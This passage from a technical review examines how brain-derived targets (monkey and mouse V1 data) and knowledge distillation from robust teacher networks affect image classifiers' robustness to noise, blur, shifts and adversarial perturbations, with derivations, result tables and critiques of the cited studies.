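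The training loss is the one introduced earlier, with a trainable noise level σ for each task:

total loss = C / σ_c² + N / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

C is the classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. N is the mean squared error between the network's spike counts and the target spike counts.

The formula comes from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, who wanted one network to label the pixels of an image and estimate their depth. They found that performance depended heavily on the relative weights of the losses, and that searching for good weights by hand could take days per trial. They derived the weights from a simple model of noise instead. Suppose a measured target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The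 negative log probability of the target is then, apart from a constant,

(squared error) / (2σ²) + log σ

For classification, they divided the network's category scores by σ² before converting them to probabilities, so a larger σ makes the answers less confident. With a simplification that is exact only when σ is 1, this gives the classification loss divided by σ², plus log σ. This is why only the neural loss has a factor of 2 in its denominator.

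The best values of σ_c and σ_n for given losses follow from setting the two derivatives to zero:

−2C / σ_c³ + 1 / σ_c = 0, so σ_c² = 2C

−N / σ_n³ + 1 / σ_n = 0, so σ_n² = N

Putting these values back into the scaled losses gives

C / σ_c² = C / 2C = 1/2

N / (2σ_n²) = N / 2N = 1/2

At the optimum each scaled loss equals one half, whatever the raw losses are. For example, if the classification loss is 2 and the neural loss is 0.05, the weights are 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25 and 1 / (2 × 0.05) = 10. The neural loss gets 40 times the weight of the classification loss because it is 40 times smaller.

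The units of the targets therefore make no difference. If the researchers had expressed the spike counts in tenths of a spike, the squared error would have been 100 times larger and its weight 100 times smaller. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives this invariance in general form. Substituting the optimal values into the whole formula also simplifies it:

total loss = ½ log C + ½ log N + constant

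A 10% reduction in either loss counts the same in the formula, so there is no setting for how much weight the neural data gets. To vary its influence, Safarani and colleagues changed the amount of neural data used in training.

In practice the weights may be some way from these values. In *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) started two otherwise similar training runs with different weights, which took about 100 passes through the data, a quarter of the training, to converge. Equal losses also don't mean equal influence, because the shared layers change according to how steeply each loss varies with their parameters, and two losses of one half can have very different slopes. Safarani and colleagues' statement that the two tasks contribute equally to learning by definition is therefore strictly true only of the values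 of the scaled losses.

### Five networks

The experiment compares five networks. "MTL" in their names stands for multi-task learning.

| Network | Images used for classification | Auxiliary target | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Clean | None | Robustness from the labels alone |
| Oracle | Clean and corrupted for the early layers, clean for the later ones | None | The most that robust early layers can achieve |
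| MTL-Oracle | Clean | Responses estimated from the Oracle's early layers | Whether robustness can pass through targets on clean images |
| MTL-Monkey | Clean | Responses estimated by the Monkey Predictor | The effect of the V1 data |
| MTL-Shuffled | Clean | The MTL-Monkey targets, assigned to the wrong images | The effect of a second loss with no information about the image |

The Oracle is a ceiling designed for this set-up. A network with all its layers trained on corrupted images would be an unfair comparison, because the V1 targets affect only the first five layers. The researchers trained the Oracle on clean and corrupted images, with an added loss that pushes conv-3-1 to give the same output for different corrupted versions of one picture, which concentrates the robustness in the early layers. They then froze those layers, reset the later layers to random values and retrained the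 later layers on clean images only.

The targets for MTL-Oracle came from a readout attached to the frozen Oracle and trained for ten passes to predict the monkey recordings. They are therefore also estimates of how V1 neurons would respond, but computed from robust features. MTL-Oracle came close to the Oracle on most corruptions, so the method can transfer robustness, much as distillation does, even though the targets are used to train only the first five layers. However, the targets indirectly expose MTL-Oracle to the test corruptions.

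MTL-Oracle also makes the main experiment easier to interpret. It uses the same images, shared layers and form of loss as MTL-Monkey, so if MTL-Monkey had failed while MTL-Oracle succeeded, the monkey data would have been the likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because the V1 readout may itself have contributed to MTL-Oracle's gain. Training on targets taken directly from the Oracle's activations would have separated the readout's effect from the Oracle's.

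### Which corruptions improved, and by how much

MTL-Monkey was more accurate than the Baseline on 9 of the 14 corruptions. Its average accuracy was higher on the noise, blur and digital groups, but no better on the weather group. Its largest relative gain, on pixelation, and its worst result, on contrast, were both in the digital group. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training, which use no brain data, also do poorly on low contrast. Safarani and colleagues mention a similar weakness on weather in a network by Dapello and colleagues (2020), whose first stage is designed to imitate V1.

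The researchers also trained a network on the recorded responses, without the predictor. The robustness scores in the table are accuracy ratios relative to the Baseline. They come from three training runs per network, and the clean accuracies come from five.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.3% | 100% |
| MTL with predicted responses (MTL-Monkey) | 46.3% | 118% |
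| MTL with recorded responses | – | 109% |
| MTL-Shuffled | 44.7% | 98% |

Safarani and colleagues offer two reasons why estimated responses work twice as well as recorded ones. The estimates cover all 100,000 classification images, whereas the recordings cover 24,000 other photographs, so with recordings the two tasks have different inputs. The estimates also lack trial-to-trial noise. Both reasons are plausible, and training on estimated responses to only the 24,000 photographs the monkeys viewed would have been an easy way to separate them.

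The Monkey Predictor's targets may also be easier to match because its estimates come from the same layer of the same kind of network as the classifier. These targets may reflect properties of the predictor as well as of the neurons. The 109% from recordings is therefore better evidence that the neurons' own responses help, though the effect is smaller and was measured over only three runs.

The ResNet-50 accuracies that Rusak and colleagues reported help put the 118% score in context. By the same formula, and again without glass blur, AugMix would score about 127% and training with Gaussian noise about 134%. Much of the Gaussian figure comes from the three noise corruptions, and over the other eleven it is about 110%. The comparison is rough, since ResNet-50 is a different network and works with much larger colour images, but it suggests that the V1 targets gave a moderate benefit, smaller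 than that of a good augmentation method but not negligible in comparison.

This benefit came with a loss of three points of clean accuracy. The Baseline's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across runs, so the loss is probably real but its exact size is uncertain. Adding a second target does not always lower clean accuracy, since MTL-Oracle reached 49.6%, slightly above the Baseline. MTL-Monkey's lower clean accuracy also rules out the explanation that its gain came from being a better classifier on all images.

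MTL-Shuffled's lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of why it did worse than MTL-Monkey on corrupted images. If accuracy under corruption rises in proportion to clean accuracy, giving MTL-Shuffled the clean accuracy of MTL-Monkey would raise its score from 98% to about 101%, still far below MTL-Monkey's 118%.

The same arithmetic suggests that the shuffled targets had some effect of their own. MTL-Shuffled's clean accuracy was 9% lower than the Baseline's in relative terms, but its robustness score was only 2% lower. Training on meaningless targets may have made the network slightly less sensitive to corruptions while making it a worse classifier overall. If so, some of MTL-Monkey's improvement could have the same source, though most of it would still depend on matching each image to its own targets.

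### More neural data and more robustness

If the content of the V1 data is what improves robustness, networks that predict V1 better should also be more robust. Safarani and colleagues tested this by training five networks at each of 12 ratios of neural to classification data, from 1:15 to 5:1. They measured how much of the variance in real V1 responses each network could explain.

Networks that explained more of the variance in V1 responses were more robust, but so were networks with higher clean accuracy. The researchers therefore fitted a linear regression with both factors, and each was associated with robustness when the other was held constant (p < 0.0001 for both). The coefficient for neural prediction was 54.7. If robustness is in percentage points, as in their plots, networks that explained an extra tenth of the variance scored about 5.5 points higher on average at the same clean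 accuracy.

For networks trained on shuffled targets, the coefficient was only 0.26. The difference is large but hard to interpret, because a network trained on shuffled responses should predict real ones very poorly. The coefficient describes how robustness changes as prediction improves, and prediction may not have improved meaningfully across these networks.

The regression also doesn't establish whether better neural prediction causes greater robustness, because changing the ratio changes both, along with the balance of the two tasks in training. The dose-response pattern supports the view that the V1 targets cause the gain, but it can't show that resemblance to V1 is the property responsible. Any useful auxiliary target might produce a similar curve if networks that learned it better also became more robust.

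### What the shared layers respond to

To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers developed a method they call constrained reconstruction. It starts with a noisy image x₀ and the activations f(x₀) it produces at conv-3-1. The method then looks for another image x that produces nearly the same activations while using only a limited amount of contrast:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖², subject to ‖x‖² ≤ r²

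The limit r makes the method informative. If r is large, the best solution is the original image, including its noise. A small r doesn't allow enough contrast to reproduce everything, so the search uses what is available for the parts of the image that affect the activations most, showing what the layer is sensitive to.

An approximation shows how this works. Any image is a sum of basic patterns, and we can choose these so that each has its own sensitivity s, a measure of how strongly a change in that pattern alters the activations. The reconstruction then keeps this share of each pattern:

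share kept = s / (s + γ)

where γ grows as the limit on contrast tightens. Take a pattern with sensitivity 9, perhaps an outline, and one with sensitivity 0.25, perhaps pixel noise. With γ = 1 the reconstruction keeps 90% of the outline and 20% of the noise. With γ = 9 it keeps 50% and about 3%, so the noise almost vanishes while the outline remains visible.

Safarani and colleagues reconstructed images with Gaussian noise from all five networks. At an intermediate limit, reconstructions from the Oracle, MTL-Oracle and MTL-Monkey had less background noise and kept more of the picture's structure than those from the Baseline. MTL-Monkey also emphasized edges and object boundaries slightly more, whereas the two Oracle networks tended to preserve the whole image.

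These are judgements by eye from example pictures. The researchers also chose the optimisation algorithm that worked best for each network, using one for all the MTL networks and another for the Baseline and the Oracle. Some of the difference between the Baseline and MTL-Monkey pictures could come from the algorithm, although the same algorithm produced clean-looking reconstructions for the Oracle and noisy ones for the Baseline.

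Safarani and colleagues concluded that MTL-Monkey's robustness might come partly, but not entirely, from filtering out high spatial frequencies, which contain much of the noise. They took the strength of each frequency in an MTL-Monkey reconstruction and imposed it on the original noisy image. If the network only filtered frequencies, the resulting image should have looked like the reconstruction, but it had more background noise and weaker edges. A later analysis of this model examined the same question.

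The emphasis on outlines suggested a link with salience, the tendency of some parts of a scene to attract the eye. One theory of V1 holds that its activity marks such places. The researchers took 70 undistorted photographs with structured backgrounds and used DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look, to mark the salient region in each. For every reconstruction they measured the share of the image's total squared contrast that fell inside this region, and compared it with the share in the original:

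salience gain = (share in reconstruction − share in original) / (1 − share in original)

For example, if the salient region has 40% of the squared contrast in the original and 70% in the reconstruction, the gain is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. A gain of 1 would mean that all the contrast in the reconstruction was in the salient region.

Under tight and moderate limits, MTL-Monkey emphasised salient regions more than the Baseline and the Oracle did. In most cases it also emphasised them more than the frequency-matched images did, though by a smaller margin. Under a loose limit the differences shrank, as expected, because every network could reproduce nearly the full image.

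Safarani and colleagues call this finding "purely correlational". Main objects in photographs tend to have strong outlines, so any network that favours edges would probably score well on this measure, whether or not salience affects robustness. Researchers could test for a causal role by training a network to emphasise salient regions, without any V1 data, and checking whether it becomes more robust to corruptions. If it did, the Oracle and MTL-Monkey might be robust for different reasons, as Safarani and colleagues point out, and combining their targets might help more than using either alone.

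### How far the result reaches

These results are all based on one architecture, one point where the tasks divide, and neurons from two animals. The images are small and grey, and even the Baseline classifies only about half of the clean ones correctly. Current image models are far more accurate, and might not benefit as such a weak network does.

Low accuracy also makes the relative score sensitive to small changes. Under defocus blur, all five networks classified only a few per cent of the images correctly, where random guessing would get 0.5%. If a network improved from 2.0% to 2.5% on one such corruption, its ratio there would be 1.25, which would add about 1.8 points to the overall score, a tenth of MTL-Monkey's gain. The appendix plots accuracy for every corruption, which helps readers see where this could happen.

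Shuffling destroys every connection between an image and its target, so the shuffled control shows that some connection is necessary, but not that it has to come from a brain. Responses computed by a bank of simple edge filters would also vary systematically with the image and might help just as much, but the experiment doesn't test them. It also doesn't test corruptions chosen to be unlike the standard ones, so it can't show whether V1 targets help with a wider range of corruptions than augmentation does.

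No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the same network and recordings. In the closest later test, Jain and colleagues used CORnet-Z, a shallow network whose layers correspond to stages of the visual system. They aligned its V1 layer with recordings of 166 macaque V1 neurons responding to 7,250 images, while training it on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in 100 categories. Over ten runs, V1 alignment alone gave no statistically significant improvement on any of 19 corruptions.

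The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

- Jain and colleagues used recorded responses, with far fewer images and neurons. Safarani and colleagues also had a smaller gain with recordings than with predicted responses.
- Their auxiliary loss did not ask the network to predict each neuron. Two small networks transformed the layer's activations and the recorded responses, and training maximised the correlation between the results.
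- They set a stricter standard of evidence. They compared runs with matching random seeds and corrected for having tested 19 corruptions, and some apparent gains in their other experiments did not survive that correction.

Jain and colleagues suggest that a predictor network might improve their method by supplying more and cleaner targets. They also suspect that V1 is a poor choice of target, because its neurons respond differently after even a slight shift of gaze, which makes the recordings unstable. A predictor averages over much of that instability, which may be why it helped Safarani and colleagues so much. Jain and colleagues' negative result doesn't refute Safarani and colleagues' finding, but it makes it unlikely that adding V1 recordings is enough to make every small classifier robust.

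In the later study, Jain and colleagues aligned their network with V1 and two higher visual areas together, using the same correlation loss. Shuffling the data lowered robustness on all 19 corruptions, but the correctly matched data gave no significant gain over the baseline. The gap between the matched and shuffled networks came from harm done by the shuffled data, so a comparison with a shuffled control means little unless both networks are also compared with a baseline. Safarani and colleagues' result holds up under that comparison, because MTL-Shuffled scored close to the Baseline and MTL-Monkey scored well above it.

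Earlier experiments that Jain and colleagues review raise more doubt about what the V1 data contribute. Training on macaque V1 data made networks more accurate and less sensitive to wrong labels in the training set, but random targets with similar statistics worked about as well. Tolerating wrong labels is different from tolerating noisy images, so these results do not directly contradict the 98% for MTL-Shuffled. They do show that an auxiliary target can help for reasons unrelated to its content, and that whether the content matters may depend on which benefit researchers measure.

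## Copying a robust teacher network on clean images

MTL-Oracle learned from a robust network indirectly, through estimates of how monkey neurons would respond. A student network can also copy a robust teacher network directly, by learning to match targets that the teacher supplies. This is called distillation. It needs no brain recordings, and the teacher can supply targets for any image.

It is less clear whether robustness transfers to the student when both networks process only clean images. The best-known experiments measured resistance to adversarial attacks, and others measured tolerance of shifted digits. Only a few, mostly from 2025 and 2026, measured accuracy under corruptions such as noise and blur.

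### The distillation loss

A classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a teacher's scores for the photograph of the Persian cat are 5 for Persian cat, 2 for tabby and 0 for toy poodle. The probabilities are then about 95%, 5% and under 1%. Unlike the label, which gives only the right answer, these probabilities also indicate that the picture looks more like a tabby than a poodle.

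To give the less likely categories more influence, researchers usually divide all the scores by a number t, the temperature, before converting them. At t = 5 the same scores give 52%, 29% and 19%. The usual loss is

loss = α × t² × KL(student, teacher) + (1 − α) × label loss

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two networks give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. The factor t² compensates for the smaller gradients caused by dividing the scores. The weight α sets the balance between matching the teacher and fitting the labels, and at α = 1 the student is trained without the labels.

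This is a two-target loss like the earlier ones. In the V1 experiment, each target had its own output layers, but here both losses apply to the same output. If the teacher is wrong or unsure about a training image, no output can match both targets.

### Why agreement on clean images is not enough

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its correct category depends on whether x₁ is positive or negative. The clean images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The teacher computes x₁, and the student computes x₁ + 5x₂.

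| Image | Teacher's output | Student's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), clean | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), clean | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −0.3), noisy | 1 | −0.5 |

The two networks give the same output on every clean image, so any loss that compares their outputs is zero. The teacher does not use x₂, so it is still always right when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to x₂. The noise changes the student's output for the first image to 1 + 1.5z, where z is a standard normal random variable. This output is negative whenever z is below −0.67, so the student is wrong about 25% of the time.

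More training would not help, because x₂ is zero in every clean image. Changing the student's weight on x₂ therefore does not affect the loss, and the weight stays at its initial value.

A little variation in the clean images removes the problem. Suppose x₂ varies between clean images with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of x₁. The student still classifies practically all of them correctly, so its accuracy gives no sign of trouble. But its outputs now differ from the teacher's. If w is the student's weight on x₂, the mean squared difference is

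w² × 0.05²

which is 0.0625 at w = 5 and zero only at w = 0. Distillation therefore drives w to zero, and the student becomes robust even to noise far larger than anything in the clean images.

How fast w shrinks depends heavily on how much x₂ varies. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on this loss halves w about every 1,400 steps. If x₂ varied a tenth as much, halving w would take about 139,000 steps. Sharp photographs vary a lot in shape and lighting but very little in the way that pixel noise would change them, so distillation on clean images may correct a student's sensitivity to noise only slowly.

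The example is also too optimistic because its student is linear. A linear student that agrees with its teacher near the clean images agrees with it everywhere, but a neural network may not. In *HARD*, Nix, Burg and Sinz (2023) trained a small network to copy the function cos(x) from a limited set of inputs. The network fitted the training points but did not follow the curve between or beyond them.

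Another remedy is to train the student to match the teacher's slopes as well as its outputs. At any clean image, the teacher's output changes at a rate of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, while the student's rates are 1 and 5. Penalizing the difference would push w to zero even if x₂ never varied. The slopes can be computed from the networks, so this method also needs only clean images.

### Adversarial attacks

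In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether a student network distilled on clean images inherits its teacher's resistance to attacks. They used teachers trained in the ordinary way, with adversarial training, or with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also rewards consistent outputs. They distilled these teachers into MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, using only the teachers' outputs as targets (α = 1). They then attacked the students in 20 steps, each altering the image to raise the student's loss, without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255.

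| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 76.9% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 92.5% | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 85.6% | 56.6% | 21.7% |
| WideResNet, adversarial | CIFAR-100 | 59.9% | 25.5% | 28.4% | 1.3% |

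The student of the robust ResNet-18 kept 86% of its teacher's accuracy under attack without training on any attacked images. A student of an ordinary teacher gained no robustness, so distillation alone did not produce it. Students of the much larger WideResNet teachers gained far less robustness than the ResNet-18's student, even though their teachers were at least as robust as the ResNet-18.

The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet reached 92.5% on clean images, eight points above its teacher, so it can't have been a faithful copy. A large teacher may fit its training images so well that its outputs for them are nearly the same as the labels, which would leave the student little else to learn from. This can't fully explain the lost robustness, because the TRADES student matched its teacher's clean accuracy and still lost most of the teacher's robustness.

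*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that more robust teachers can also fail to produce more robust students when the students train on attacked images. It links successful transfer to how often attacks designed against the student also fool the teacher.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that cropping and flipping the clean images makes the student more robust, as the small example would suggest. Without either, a student reached 32.1% accuracy under attack. Mirror flips raised this to 35.4%, random crops to 37.3%, and both together to 38.2%. Each crop or flip adds another point at which training compares the student's output with the teacher's. Adding images altered to fool the teacher raised accuracy by only another 0.1 points.

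Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, reached the opposite conclusion, that standard distillation fails to preserve adversarial robustness. On ImageNet, they distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, the teacher's accuracy was 59.4% and the student's was 1.5%, slightly below the 2.0% of a ResNet-18 trained on labels alone.

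Most of the disagreement comes from the weight on the labels. Shao and colleagues gave the labels and the teacher equal weight, whereas Goldblum and colleagues ignored the labels in their main experiments. When Goldblum and colleagues varied α for the student of the robust ResNet-18, the robustness vanished quickly:

| α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76.9% | 38.2% |
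| 0.99 | 82.9% | 28.4% |
| 0.95 | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| 0.90 | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| 0.50 | 92.1% | 2.7% |

Even a 1% weight on the labels reduced the student's robustness by a quarter. This teacher misclassifies almost a quarter of clean test images, and a student that also learns from the labels can do much better on them by using details that the teacher does not use. Those details appear to be easy to attack. Temperature had a much smaller effect, with accuracy under attack of 35.4% at t = 1 and 38.2% at t = 30.

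Both teams also ran nearly the same experiment, distilling a TRADES-trained WideResNet into MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. The student scored 21.7% under attack when trained without labels and 6.0% when the label and distillation losses had equal weight. The teams' results are therefore compatible, since the two papers use "standard distillation" to mean different things. Later work has tended to accept the conclusion that clean distillation does not transfer robustness. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, define clean distillation as combining both losses and cite Goldblum and colleagues for its apparent failure to transfer robustness.

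On CIFAR-10, even with equal weights, distillation on clean images transferred some of the teacher's robustness to very small changes. When Shao and colleagues limited changes to 1/255 per pixel value, MobileNetV2 scored 7.4% after ordinary training and 42.7% after distillation, compared with 82.4% for the teacher.

### Matching input gradients

To pass on more, Shao and colleagues added a term that matches slopes:

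loss = label loss + distillation loss + λ × ‖g(student) − g(teacher)‖

where each g is the gradient of that network's label loss with respect to the pixels, and each of the first two losses has a weight of its own. The gradient describes how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

They proved that under two assumptions the student is at least as robust as its teacher. The first is a perfect student, for which the whole loss is zero on every training image. The second is local linearity, which means that both networks behave like linear functions throughout the region where the teacher's answer is stable. For any small change ε within that region, the argument is

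student(x + ε) = student(x) + ε·slope = teacher(x) + ε·slope = teacher(x + ε)

The middle step relies on the outputs and slopes matching at x. Without the extra term, only the outputs have to match, and the student can behave differently from the teacher as soon as the image changes, as in the two-number example.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because no real student reaches zero loss and real networks are only roughly linear over small distances. The proof also wrongly assumes that matching the gradient of the label loss matches the gradients of all the category scores. With two categories, matching the loss gradient is enough to determine the decision, but with more than two, differences between the scores' gradients can cancel out.

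The method nevertheless worked much better than plain distillation. On ImageNet, the ResNet-18 student's accuracy under attack rose from 1.5% to 37.5%, although its clean accuracy fell from 66.3% to 54.2%. A vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) that started from existing trained weights improved from 24.6% to 50.4% under attack, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 77.7%. On CIFAR-10, the MobileNetV2 student improved from 6.0% to 17.8% at the largest attack size, still far below its teacher's 56.7%.

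Shao and colleagues also measured the mismatch between the teacher's and student's gradients on CIFAR-10. It was 4.10 for a student trained only on labels, 1.96 after plain distillation and 0.59 with the gradient term. Plain distillation halved the mismatch without comparing gradients, probably because natural variation between images reveals part of the teacher's gradient.

None of these experiments measured accuracy on noisy, blurred or foggy images. The guarantee would cover few such images, because most corruptions change an image more than the attacks do. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, changes about half of all pixel values by more than 8/255. A student might also inherit its teacher's weaknesses, and adversarially trained networks do badly under fog and low contrast.

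### Shifted digits

The robust teachers in the attack experiments had trained on attacked images, but a teacher can also be tolerant because of its architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so when an object moves, the network's internal response moves with it, a property called shift equivariance. Combined with pooling, which summarises responses over neighbouring positions, this lets the network recognise a digit in an unfamiliar position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has separate weights for every pixel, so it must learn to recognise the digit in each position separately.

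Distilling a convolutional teacher into an MLP tests the strictest version of the question because neither network has trained on shifted images. The drawback is that shifting a digit is very different from adding noise or fog.

Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, ran this test on MNIST, a set of centred handwritten digits, and found that the student acquired much of the teacher's tolerance. Nix, Shrinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Can Functional Transfer Methods Capture Simple Inductive Biases?*, concluded that existing methods fail to transfer even shift equivariance. They also showed mathematically that this property is not guaranteed to transfer when the student is trained to match the teacher's pattern of similarities between responses to different images. The follow-up study *HARD* repeated the test with two pairs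 of networks. The last column of the table below gives the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closed.

| Study | Teacher and student | Test digits | Student alone | Distilled student | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | Convolutional, MLP | Resized | 79.4% | 90.4% | 96.2% | 65% |
| Abnar and colleagues | Convolutional, MLP | Shifted | 37.3% | 51.0% | 98.1% | 23% |
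| Nix and colleagues, *HARD* | Convolutional, MLP | Shifted | 35.2% | 40.3% | 91.3% | 9% |
| Nix and colleagues, *HARD* | ResNet-18, vision transformer | Shifted | 40.4% | 44.7% | 92.8% | 8% |

The papers' results on shifted digits are more alike than their titles and abstracts suggest. Every distilled student improved but remained at least 47 points below its teacher. The gain was larger in the 2020 study, but the teachers and training details also differed, and no experiment has isolated the reason. Resizing may be easier to learn than shifting because a resized digit stays in the middle of the image and overlaps the original, while a shifted digit covers pixels that are blank in most training images. Those pixels resemble x₂ in the small example.

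As a control, Abnar and colleagues used another MLP as the teacher. Accuracy rose to only 39.5% on shifted digits and 83.9% on resized ones. Most of the gain therefore depended on the teacher's architecture, though learning from probabilities instead of labels seems to have helped a little by itself. However, a later workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Teaching Symmetry Invariances*, tested four pairs of networks, each with a different built-in invariance, and found that distillation failed to transfer any of the invariances.

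Nix and colleagues suspected that the training images were to blame, and in *HARD* they let a third network, the augmentor, alter them. The augmentor learns to produce images on which student and teacher disagree as much as possible while the teacher's own output stays the same:

maximise λ₁ × (difference between student and teacher on the altered image) − λ₂ × (change in the teacher's output)

Training alternates between improving the augmentor and teaching the student to match the teacher on the altered images. In the two-number example, the augmentor would quickly learn to change x₂, because doing so affects the student's output but not the teacher's.

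For the digits, the augmentor could shift, rotate, resize and shear the image. It learned to shift the digits, and accuracy on shifted digits rose from 40.3% to 68.9% for the MLP and from 44.7% to 84.1% for the vision transformer. The teachers evidently had knowledge that the students did not get from centred digits. But these students had trained on shifted digits, so the result is not evidence about training on clean images. The augmentor learned which shifts to apply, but the researchers had made shifting one of its options.

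Training the students on the same random shifts used in the test, without a teacher, gave 86.5% and 93.7%. When the distortion is known, augmentation is simpler and more effective. The 2022 study's own method, which learns a model of the teacher's equivariance and trains the student to have the same property, reached 95.2% with the MLP and 84.0% with the vision transformer.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions

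Several distillation studies report results on corrupted images but do not train the student only on clean images. In *HARD*, a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher had a mean corruption error of 88.1 on ImageNet-C, and one distilled from a ResNet-50 trained on DeepAugment and AugMix images had 69.2. However, only the distilled ResNet-18 was trained on AugMix images, so the improvement can't be credited to the teacher.

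In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled students on mixup images, each a weighted average of two photographs. The students became more accurate and much less overconfident. The paper also cites earlier work in which distillation on such images improved robustness to corruptions, but mixup is a form of data augmentation, so that improvement can't be credited to the teacher alone. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes the reverse of the clean-image method. The teacher processes the clean image, while the student processes a distorted version and learns to produce the same representation.

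Plain distillation seems to help only slightly. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) compares it with label-only training for six standard pairs of networks. Distillation lowered the mean corruption error in all six, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. In one pair, the error fell from 87.0 to 86.2. The consistency suggests a real effect, but the error would also fall if the student were simply a better classifier.

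A teacher trained on more varied images may pass on more robustness. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion* (2025) combines a teacher trained on clean CIFAR-100 images with CLIP. The resulting students were more robust to several corruptions than students of the CIFAR-100 teacher alone. CLIP's training data included distorted web images, so the students were indirectly exposed to distortions.

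Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) ran the closest test of the question in *BIRD*. They trained teachers to withstand the 15 main corruptions of ImageNet-C, then trained students on clean images only. They tested on the benchmark's four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which neither the teachers nor the students had trained on. This design is stricter than MTL-Oracle's, whose targets came from a network trained on the test corruptions themselves.

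The teachers were also trained on simpler datasets. A teacher trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, for instance, guided a student learning the 200 categories of Tiny ImageNet. The student could not copy the teacher's category probabilities, so it matched an inner layer instead. BIRD's auxiliary loss compares which images in a batch the two networks represent as similar. Pogoncheff and Beyeler compared this with two older methods. Hints matches the activation values of the same layers through a linear mapping. Learning without Forgetting starts from the robust network and retrains it on the new clean images, penalizing changes in its last layer of features.

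The table shows the change in percentage points relative to a network trained only on labels, averaged over three architectures. The first three result columns cover the full test set, which includes both clean and corrupted images.

| Teacher's data, student's data | Hints | Learning without Forgetting | BIRD | BIRD, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +4.5 | −2.4 |
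| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | +0.3 | +1.0 | +3.0 | −3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | +0.3 | +3.3 | +4.4 | −2.8 |

Since clean accuracy fell, the gains must come from the corrupted images. They are modest but consistent. BIRD had the highest average in all nine combinations of architecture and dataset, although Learning without Forgetting nearly tied it in one. The students in the first row recovered about a third of the gap to a network trained directly on corrupted images. The Hints students had the same teachers and used the same layers, so the improvement depended on which property of the layer the students matched, not only on adding a second loss.

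The test is less strict than it looks for two reasons. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur were new to the teachers, but they closely resemble corruptions the teachers were trained on. Pogoncheff and Beyeler also chose which layers to match partly by measuring how useful each layer's features remained on corrupted images, so some information from those images shaped the students' training even though the students never trained on them. This second problem is probably minor, since moving a few layers away from the chosen one made little difference.

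The researchers trained 144 teachers on different datasets and random subsets of the corruptions to find out which work best, and paired each with ResNet-50 students on three datasets. The best single predictor of a student's robustness was how well the teacher's features indicated the right category on corrupted images, which accounted for more than half of the variation between students. Adding two measures of how useful the features were for the student's own task raised the share to between 74% and 86%. Teachers based on AlexNet, the weakest architecture, often did not help.

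A small teacher could still improve a much larger student. A MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-152, a network 25 times its size, from 24.4% to 28.6% on clean and corrupted Tiny ImageNet images. Someone could therefore train a small network on distorted images from a simple dataset once and use it to improve larger networks, although the robustness would still originally come from distorted images.

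## Matching image similarities from mouse V1, or from pixels

BIRD's students learned which images a robust network represents as similar. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) had already trained a network to match similarities of this kind, measured in the visual cortex of mice. It classified about half of the noisiest test images correctly, compared with about a fifth for the same network trained without the mouse data. Later work got much the same robustness from similarities between raw pixels, so it is unclear what the mouse data contributed.

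### From mouse neurons to a matrix of similarities

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools let researchers record about 8,000 of their neurons at once, with a microscope that detects light from active cells. Each mouse had its head held still but could run on a treadmill while it viewed greyscale ImageNet photographs, which measured 64 × 36 pixels and appeared for half a second each. In each recording session, the mouse viewed 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 ten times each.

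The repeated photographs reveal how reliable each neuron is. The researchers multiplied each neuron's responses by a weight:

weight = (spread of its average response across images) / (spread of its responses to the same image)

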